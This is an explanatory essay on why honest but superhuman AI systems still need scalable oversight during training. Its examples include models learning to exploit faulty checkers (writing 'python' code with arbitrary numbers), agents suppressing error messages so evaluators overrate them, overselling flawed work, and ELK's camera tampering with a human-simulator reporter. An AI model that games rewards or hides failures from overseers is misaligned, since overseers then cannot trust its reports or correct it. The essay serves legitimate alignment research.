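# Why honest but superhuman AI systems still require scalable oversight for training

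## What honesty, superhuman tasks and training signals mean here

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to judge AI work that people cannot judge reliably on their own. Developers train a model largely by scoring its outputs, and those scores are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. A deceptive model makes judging harder because it may work against its judges, but judging can be difficult even when the model is honest.

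*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI research agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next, more capable model is safe. Someone then has to judge how strong the evidence is altogether. Suppose the agent does this, and each paper alone doubles the odds that the new model is safe. If the ten are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten depend on one shared assumption about how such models work, the multiplier can be as low as 2. The agent believes its papers are independent and says so. It has no hidden goal and conceals nothing. Reviewers can check each paper's code and statistics, but no available expert can tell whether the ten overlap in some way that nobody has noticed. The reviewers find the argument persuasive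 and give it a high score.

### From ratings to changes in a model

A language model is first trained to continue text. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe for turning it into an assistant, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on good answers to questions. Next, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second language model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

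Given a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model returns a score r(x, y). In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers y to a rival answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r until these chances fit people's recorded choices between answers as well as possible. Developers use a reward model because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, they want the reward to reflect human preferences without asking a human every time. The reward in this kind of training therefore comes from human judgement or, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from "a learned proxy of human preference".

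How a score changes the model is easiest to follow with numbers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes sampling 16 answers to each question and comparing every answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. The "advantage" of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

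Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty term limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

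In this calculation, an answer's correctness and the model's sincerity in giving it can affect the outcome only through r, the training signal. If r comes from a rater who finds a mistaken argument convincing, the update reinforces the mistake. Collecting more ratings does not help when raters err the same way every time (a systematic error).

The rater can be another AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes handing much of the judging to cheaper AI systems, and says that these judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. Researchers who train models to reason outside mathematics and code have often used a second language model as a stand-in verifier, according to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025). DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models, DeepSeek-V3,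 had compared. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company averaged the verdicts. This offsets a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but not errors that DeepSeek-V3 makes regardless of the order.

### Honesty, truth, competence and the absence of scheming

In ordinary speech, to call an adviser honest is often to say that one can rely on the advice. That runs several things together. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from truth with three letters: S for what a model states, B for what it believes, and T for the ground truth, which is the correct verdict whether or not any rater can reach it. A model lies when S differs from B and it intends its audience to accept S. It is inaccurate when B differs from T. A model can pass either comparison and fail the other. (There is a standing dispute about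 whether language models believe anything. Ren and colleagues get round it by counting as a belief the answer that a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.)

Suppose a language model trained only on physics texts printed before 1887 is asked whether light needs a medium to travel through. It answers that light travels through the luminiferous aether, as physicists of the period widely held. The model is honest because its answer matches its belief, but the answer is wrong because there is no aether. A panel of leading physicists from 1880 would have given it full marks. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of experts across a whole field being wrong. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

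Competence is the ability to get a task right when trying to. It differs from truth because a competent model can still make mistakes and an incompetent one can be right by luck. Competence also limits what honesty can achieve, since even a sincere model cannot report a flaw in its own argument that it is unable to see. Ratings directly reward competence at satisfying the rater, which matches competence at the task only to the extent that the rater can tell good work from bad.

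Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They point out that a model that isn't scheming can still misbehave in isolated ways, for instance by reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A model that isn't scheming can also be dishonest. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, all of which can be explained without a long-range plan.

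The argument for oversight has to hold even for a model that is honest in a strong sense, meaning that its statements match its beliefs and it pursues no hidden goal. Such a model may still have false beliefs or lack competence. Assuming this much honesty concedes a lot to sceptics of oversight. When Ren and colleagues pressured 30 models from early 2025 or before to lie, none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Their results also suggest that honesty and accuracy differ in practice as well as in definition. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so larger models tended to know more and, if anything, to lie more readily. However, Ren and colleagues could score accuracy only because every question in their benchmark has a known answer, so their figures describe honesty about checkable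 facts.

### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

For some tasks, the training signal does not depend on anybody's opinion. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, a game ends in a win or a loss, and a program passes or fails its tests. Lambert and his co-workers named training on such outcomes "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024. DeepSeek-AI used it for the first version of its reasoning model. A simple rule compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran its code against prepared tests. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. With many attempts per problem and a majority vote, it reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor.

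An average competitor is not a demanding standard, but the limit on performance matters more here than the score. No human rates the answers, so the result isn't limited by what humans can judge. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that the method could solve any task that a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans". The case for scalable oversight is compatible with this claim.

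For general requests, where it lacked such checks, the company relied on reward models. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used the preference-based reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that training against it for longer could lead to reward hacking. The company names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct.

A task is verifiable only to the extent that a mechanical check captures what people want from the work. DeepSeek-AI used a rule to score only the final answer and the format, so a correct answer with a faulty derivation earned the full accuracy reward. Similarly, code that passes a limited set of tests may still be broken.

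Fuzzy tasks are tasks without clear criteria of success. They can still provide a reliable training signal. For example, people easily recognise a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as a fuzzy task on which human feedback is reliable enough to train on. (DeepSeek-AI's difficulty with writing was in building an automatic reward that stands up to long optimisation, not in whether readers can tell good prose from bad.) A fuzzy task becomes hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues consider weighing ten overlapping papers to be such a task.

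A superhuman task is one on which unaided human experts cannot reliably judge the model's output. The term refers to the difficulty of judging the work, which may be much greater or smaller than the difficulty of doing it. A formal proof of a million lines is superhuman by this definition, but a proof checker can still verify it. The dispute is about superhuman tasks that are also fuzzy. These may have been rare as recently as last winter, when two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and Jan Leike in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), judged that people could still understand what models did by reading their output.

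### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where it referred to the problem of training an agent when its true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to maximise something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can score well on that measure by sweeping the mess under the rug. The remedy the paper discusses at most length is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes and has to learn which of the quicker signals predict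 it. As a simple experiment, the paper suggests showing the reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes and measuring how much more slowly the agent learns.

All of this assumes that a person can reach the right verdict with enough effort. A user who spent the hours needed to check the office, for example, would know whether it was clean.

Later writers dropped that supposition. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that with sufficiently general and intelligent systems the issue is no longer "data efficiency or human effort" but safety, because people will at some point be unable to tell whether the system is acting in their interest. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills relevant to the task. *Open Problems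 and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) holds that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time, so a few hours of careful inspection may not be enough. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to give accurate training supervision when tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. A larger budget, or better use of it, can solve the older problem of costly evaluation, but it cannot help when no available rater can reach the right verdict.

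Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the newer problem to a yes-or-no question about an output, such as whether a statement is true. He says the ground truth is "out there somewhere", but the trainers usually do not have it. He sees two broad approaches. Developers can train AI systems to help with the judging, which is scalable oversight proper, or they can train the model on what people can judge and rely on it to generalize correctly to the rest. *Scalable Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Hase, sums up one version of the second approach as "just generalize correctly".

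There are three arguments against the need for better judging, at least when the model is honest. The first, from self-reports, is that a model gives its raters the information they were missing when it says candidly where its work may be wrong. The second, from easy-to-hard generalization, is that a model trained only on tasks people can check will also perform well on tasks they can't. The third, from weak-to-strong generalization, is that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels can outperform that supervisor, because the labels draw out abilities the model already has.

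## How mistaken ratings misdirect training without any intent to deceive

All three arguments reply to the same worry, which is that training on mistaken ratings can make a model's work worse even if the model is honest. The worry rests on four premises:

1. Training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
2. On some tasks, raters make systematic errors.
3. Training finds the kinds of output that raters wrongly approve, and makes them more common.
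4. None of these steps requires the model to have a hidden goal.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because in experiments training has found some errors and left others alone.

### Only the rating enters the update

Premise 1 is close to a description of the algorithm. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general form of the update, called the policy gradient, as

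Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Ψ is a number computed from the rating, such as the advantage in DeepSeek-AI's method, and its sign determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

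The formula comes from maximising the average reward, Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y), where R is the reward for each answer. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so R remains as a multiplier after differentiation. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, the result is the average of R ∇log π over the model's own answers, which developers can estimate from a sample. The model's beliefs and abilities affect which answers appear in the sample, but R alone determines which of them the update favours. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a study of training against imperfect automatic checkers, makes the same point about the training objective. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the average reward is the probability of acceptance, regardless of how many accepted answers are correct.

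A model can improve after training on ratings that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show these gains. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think a detail of the algorithm amplified habits the model already had, while others think the test questions had leaked into its earlier training. In either case, only the ratings push a model towards or away from correct work, but the result also depends on its earlier training.

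### The same pass rate with two kinds of error

A model might produce 1,000 outputs on a hard task, 200 of them sound and 800 flawed. If a rater passes 90 per cent of the sound outputs and 30 per cent of the flawed ones, 180 sound and 240 flawed outputs earn a reward, so only 43 per cent of the rewarded outputs are sound. Whether this does any harm depends on which flawed outputs pass.

Suppose that sound outputs pass 90 per cent of the time and flawed outputs pass 30 per cent of the time, whatever the flaw. As a rough model of training, let each kind of output grow or shrink in every round in proportion to its pass rate. The ratio of sound to flawed outputs then triples each round, and after five rounds 98 per cent of the outputs are sound.

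Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general rule for chance errors of this sort. If p is the probability of a bad answer, then under a method like DeepSeek-AI's it changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the pass rate of good answers minus that of bad ones. All the other terms are positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. In the example, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and bad answers die out. A smaller J slows this down, and a negative J reverses it. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning turned into unlearning at about J = 0, as the formula predicts. (Chance errors are not always harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that under a fixed training budget, with a penalty for drifting from the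 original model, they cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points of final accuracy.)

Now suppose instead that 240 of the flawed outputs contain a flaw the rater cannot see, while the other 560 are visibly bad. The rater passes all of the 240 and none of the 560. The totals are exactly as before, with 420 passes of which 43 per cent are sound. But invisibly flawed work now earns 1.0 on average, more than the 0.9 that sound work earns. The same rough model of training gives very different results for the two kinds of error:

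| Rounds of training | Chance errors: sound | Chance errors: pass rate | Invisible flaws: sound | Invisible flaws: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 43% | 56% | 43% | 96% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% | 33% | 97% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 90% | 19% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 90% | 9% | 99% |

The first round of training improves the model equally in both versions. After that, in the version with flaws the rater cannot see, work containing those flaws replaces sound work. By the twelfth round the model performs worse than it did before training, though its pass rate has kept rising. A developer who saw only the pass rates would prefer this model to the one trained with random rating errors, whose pass rate never exceeds 90 per cent because the rater keeps rejecting a tenth of its sound work.

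A neural network is less tidy than this, because changing its parameters to favour one answer affects many others. Moya and colleagues allow for that. Let p now be the share of all answers that a checker accepts and q the share of the accepted answers that are wrong, so that the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). They show that correctness falls while reward rises when

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

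Training loses more correct work by shifting towards wrong answers than it gains by having more answers accepted. The checker accepts every correct answer, so wrong answers that pass get no more reward than correct ones. They can still become more common if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also happen to favour wrong answers that pass. They contribute more to the next update as their share of the accepted answers grows.

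### What more raters can and cannot correct

If nine raters err independently, each with the pass rates above, a majority vote passes 99.9 per cent of the sound outputs and only 10 per cent of the flawed ones. The share of rewarded outputs that are sound is then 72 per cent, or 93 per cent with 25 raters. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the principle that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

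Nine raters with the same blind spot all pass the same 240 flawed outputs. If they reject sound work only by chance, a vote among them passes the 20 sound outputs that a single rater would have failed, so 45 per cent of the outputs that pass are sound. Outputs with invisible flaws lose their slight advantage over sound work, but they still pass every time, so training does not favour the sound work.

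Real panels fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise that figure above about 2.6 (1/0.391). All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But *Agreement Overstates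 Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training does not eliminate the shared errors.

Both results concern AI raters, but human evaluators also have biases that can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out. Premise 2 therefore seems well supported. The problem may also get worse as models improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI verifier without access to the right answers caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong ones.

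Collecting more verdicts from the same rater does not expose the blind spot either. Suppose that, among the 420 outputs that pass in the version with invisible flaws, there were a second world in which the 240 are right and the 180 are wrong. The rater gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training runs identically and leaves the same record, including every gradient. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no program that reads only this record can distinguish the two worlds, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing right ones. Gathering all the ratings beforehand and training against a fixed reward model does not help either. As *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* observes, the model then learns to exploit the reward model instead of the rater.

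The proof concerns guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are correct. Outside information can help distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Moya and colleagues propose getting it through audits, which reveal the true verdict on some of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell until they added the audits, which reversed the trend. For a superhuman task, however, the auditor would need a way to determine the true verdict.

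### When training finds the errors

The example assumes that training will discover the invisible flaws. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested premise 3 in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately adding errors to an accurate checker. They trained two small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the accurate checker, both improved from about 20 per cent correct to 90 per cent. Moderate rates of random error slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and caught up.

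Wrongly accepting bad answers did more lasting damage. In one run, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6 per cent with the "python" checker. Accuracy fell less with "Certainly" because the word tended to introduce ordinary, mostly correct working. With "python", the model learned to write code and then put an arbitrary number where the program's output should be. Since these answers passed whether or not the number was right, training reinforced the code-writing and the model lost its ability to do the sums.

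This is also good evidence for premise 4. A small model guessing at decimals is very unlikely to have had a secret plan, and its failure can be explained without one.

A rater's average error rate is also a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain margin on either side of the true value with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse models, apparently because it consistently pushed their answers too high or too low.

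Gupta and Joshi describe a case closer than arithmetic to the fuzzy tasks on which the argument for oversight depends. AI judges scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training against a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Even so, when other AI judges compared the answers without the list, they preferred those of the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The list had left out something that mattered, and a better judge could not correct this by applying the same list.

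In other cases, training clearly did not exploit an error. When a trigger produced a false pass only half the time, the arithmetic models did not learn to exploit it. Triggers that were already rare and tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer. In a study of programming tests that accepted some bad code, the errors inflated the training reward but did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on other problems was unaffected.

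Premise 3 therefore holds under two conditions. The model has to produce the wrongly approved kind of output often enough for the reward to reinforce it, and the outputs have to share something that the model can learn to repeat. The 240 invisible flaws in the example meet the first condition by construction, since they occur in 24 per cent of all outputs. If they were unrelated slips, training could not reinforce them as a kind, and they would behave much like chance errors. The hypothetical research agent that treats ten overlapping papers as independent evidence is more worrying, because treating evidence as independent is a general habit that it could repeat whenever it combines studies, making each conclusion look stronger. Bowkis and colleagues accordingly expect optimisation to concentrate an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

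Researchers don't yet know how often large models learn such habits in training. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, few use models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The researchers in these studies could measure the damage only because they knew the right answers.

Occasional access to a correct checker helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at every tenth training step was mostly enough when the errors would otherwise have made accuracy level off, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

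### How rewarded errors can erode honesty

The model in the example has not lied. Neither it nor the rater could see the flaw in its work, which it sincerely described as sound. Suppose the model then becomes able to recognise the flaw but its raters still cannot. If it knows how to repair the flaw, it can submit sound work, which passes 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the rater will fail the output if the model mentions the flaw and pass it if the model leaves the flaw out. With the original mix of ratings, DeepSeek-AI's formula gives an output that admits the flaw an advantage of about −0.85 and one that conceals it an advantage of about +1.18.

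Training therefore rewards overselling. A model that calls its work sound while believing it is flawed is no longer honest, though it may have no aim beyond the task. A model could also stay honest but check its work less. If it reports the flaws it finds, and those reports lower its score, it can score higher by looking less carefully. Its statements about its work would still be sincere, but raters would learn less and less from them.

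*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem formally for evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent does. In one example, an agent has to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log of what each command printed. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. An evaluator who finds no message about an installation cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried it and hid the failure. If the evaluator isn't sceptical enough, hiding the failure gets the best rating. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the agent's behaviour makes the human systematically overestimate how well it did. Partial information can also lead an agent to print a long log that the human would rather not read, to make sure that a success gets noticed.

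The examples are intentionally simple, and if raters were sceptical enough about missing messages, an AI system would gain nothing by hiding them. Scepticism is harder to apply to a flaw that no rater has thought of, because the log has no gap to make raters suspicious.

Better detection might slow the erosion. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, agree that training on an imperfect signal can accidentally teach a model to deceive. While labelling the training data, they used a lie detector to pick out suspicious responses and sent these to more expensive, trusted reviewers. As the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, undetected deception fell from 34 to 14 per cent, which should encourage anyone who expects larger models to be harder to keep honest. But the method depends on reviewers whose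 judgments are reliable, and a lie detector does not protect against mistakes that the model believes to be true.

### Whether a well-meaning model would ignore bad ratings

In the training described here, a model cannot disregard a rating it recognises as wrong, the way a conscientious student might ignore a careless examiner. The rating comes after the answer is complete, and a separate program uses it to change the model's parameters. Any disposition the model has to do good work is itself a product of those parameters, so the update can change that disposition too.

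The model's goals can still matter earlier, by affecting which answers it gives. An update can reinforce only what the model produces, and Rad and colleagues show that in their equations a kind of answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. If a model always reported the flaws it recognised, training would never have any concealment to reward. But a model that left out even one flaw in a hundred would do so two or three times in 240 outputs, and those outputs would be the ones that passed.

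Experiments suggest that a model's existing tendencies affect whether training leads it to cheat. In a study Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers trained six models on examples of problem-solving, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating, and then on a test the models could tamper with. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps. The other four, including a Llama model of similar size, cheated little or not at all. Good habits may therefore protect a model for some time, at least against a kind of cheating it seldom tries.

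Honest intentions offer no protection against flaws that the model can't detect. A model trained only on physics from before 1887 would still say that light travels through the aether, however honest it was. An honest model could report the flaws it does detect, but training has to keep it doing so, and a rater who can't see a flaw has no direct way to tell a true report from a false one.

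## Whether honesty can be taught for questions no one can check

To train a model to be honest, a developer can reward true answers to questions people can check. When people can't check a question, the developer doesn't know which answer to reward, and has to hope that a model trained to answer checkable questions truthfully will answer the others truthfully too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how that hope could fail. They call knowledge "latent" when a model has it but the people questioning the model can't see it.

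### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate how good predicted videos look, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the model would rate highly. People rate the videos rather than the actions because many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

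Suppose that one sequence of actions stops a robber, while another lets him leave with the diamond but makes the camera keep showing it on its pedestal. The two videos look the same and get the same verdict, so the search does not favor the sequence that stops the robber. This can happen even if the system has no plan to fool anyone. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

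However, the predictor must have captured the difference, because it could predict that the camera would show a diamond after the theft only by taking the tampering into account. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still in the room and get an answer that reflected this information, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. Developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened. For instance, they might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about plans nobody can follow.

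### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor may describe the world quite differently from the people who use it. It might record what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", finds the points that the diamond occupies, looks up which human category they fall under, and answers accordingly. Training could instead produce a "human simulator", which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

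| What happens | What people conclude | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A robber takes it after tampering no person could detect | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

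Only the first three situations can supply reliable training questions. Suppose people label 10,000 such questions correctly. The honest reporter and the human simulator both match every label, so their scores are equal and training does not favour the honest one. If people instead get 50 of the labels wrong in a predictable way, the honest reporter matches 9,950 labels and the human simulator still matches all 10,000, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such errors aside, because the problem exists even with perfect labels.

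The human simulator need not be trying to please anyone, though it may sound devious. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes it as just one example of a reporter that learns to reason on its own instead of reporting what the predictor has worked out.

A human simulator could also pass for honest. It would say every time, with or without pressure, that the diamond was there, so Ren and colleagues' test of belief would count its answer as a sincere mistake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Lie detectors and trained confessions face a similar difficulty if developers can calibrate them only on questions they can already answer.

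### An impossibility theorem and its condition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. Let Y be the fact in question and o the information the model observes. The answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ,

where Pr_A stands for probability according to the model's own picture of the world. In other words, an honest answer is the model's best guess. It is truthful if Y really does equal y. The reward tracks neither property directly, since it is 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

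Their first theorem concerns an evaluator who makes systematic errors during training, meaning errors that follow a learnable pattern. Any agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's standard under all conditions then simulates the evaluator. This nearly follows from how they define the reward, and actual models fall short of optimal performance. The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then approve code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

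The theorem applies to training methods that don't favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training. Real methods probably do favour some agents, because some solutions are easier to find than others. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on feedback about behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the human simulator is likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which removes the translation problem that worries Christiano and colleagues most.

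### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible world where that method produces a bad reporter. One such world defeats the method, even if that world is unlikely, so a defeated method might still work on the models that developers actually build.

One remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewer, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and the viewer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets the answer wrong, so training penalises it. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a person who checks all hundred.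 That reporter matches every label the operator can supply. It fails when the vault's AI system exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows, because the tampering would look innocent even to the most thorough person.

The obvious next step is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could help them run experiments, consider new hypotheses and follow long arguments, as scalable oversight proposes. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, leaving aside known difficulties such as obfuscated arguments in debate. In their counterexample, acquiring some kinds of knowledge may take fewer resources by training a network than by doing science. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If developers have only a little more computation than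 it took to train the predictor, the predictor may still contain knowledge that nobody has managed to explain to its overseers. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates these better-informed people.

This counterexample limits what scalable oversight can guarantee. Better judging is very valuable because it leaves fewer questions on which an honest reporter and a human simulator differ, but in the worst case some remain. This conclusion depends on the tight budget, and developers willing to spend far more on explanation than on the original training might do better.

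A third remedy leaves the labels alone and makes the human simulator expensive. Training would minimise

(errors on the training questions) + λ × (complexity of the reporter),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When both reporters make no errors, the simpler one wins. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while an honest reporter needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's terms and human ones. The breaker replies by enlarging the predictor. The human simulator stays the same size because people haven't changed, but the dictionary may grow as the predictor describes the room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. At some point it becomes the more complex of the two.

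Penalising computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, and an honest reporter can reuse the result, whereas a human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for each question. This advantage could persist as models grow, but it could disappear if the training questions require little reasoning, since simulating a person would then take little computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could choose questions hard enough to prevent this.

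Despite its list of failures, the report ends with the view that several of its techniques can deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, and that it is no longer clear that a fundamental difficulty exists. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### The case that honesty would generalize anyway

People who expect honesty to generalize need to show only that training tends to find the honest reporter first, not that it always will. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this plausible at first sight. The predictor must already understand the situation to make its predictions, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. Working out what a mistaken person would believe seems to require an extra step.

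A further reason is that the large amounts of human text used to train a language model contain many honest explanations of French grammar, for example, and few convincing but false ones, so honest answers about French are close to something the model has already learned to produce. Christiano raises this as a caveat to an experiment he had suggested earlier in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The model would not have this head start on subjects that no human understands, because nobody has written honest explanations of them. Training on human text could also make honesty harder to teach, because a language model learns by predicting what people write and so already has much of what a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues worry that as such models surpass human abilities, it will become less and less clear whether they are explaining their own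 beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

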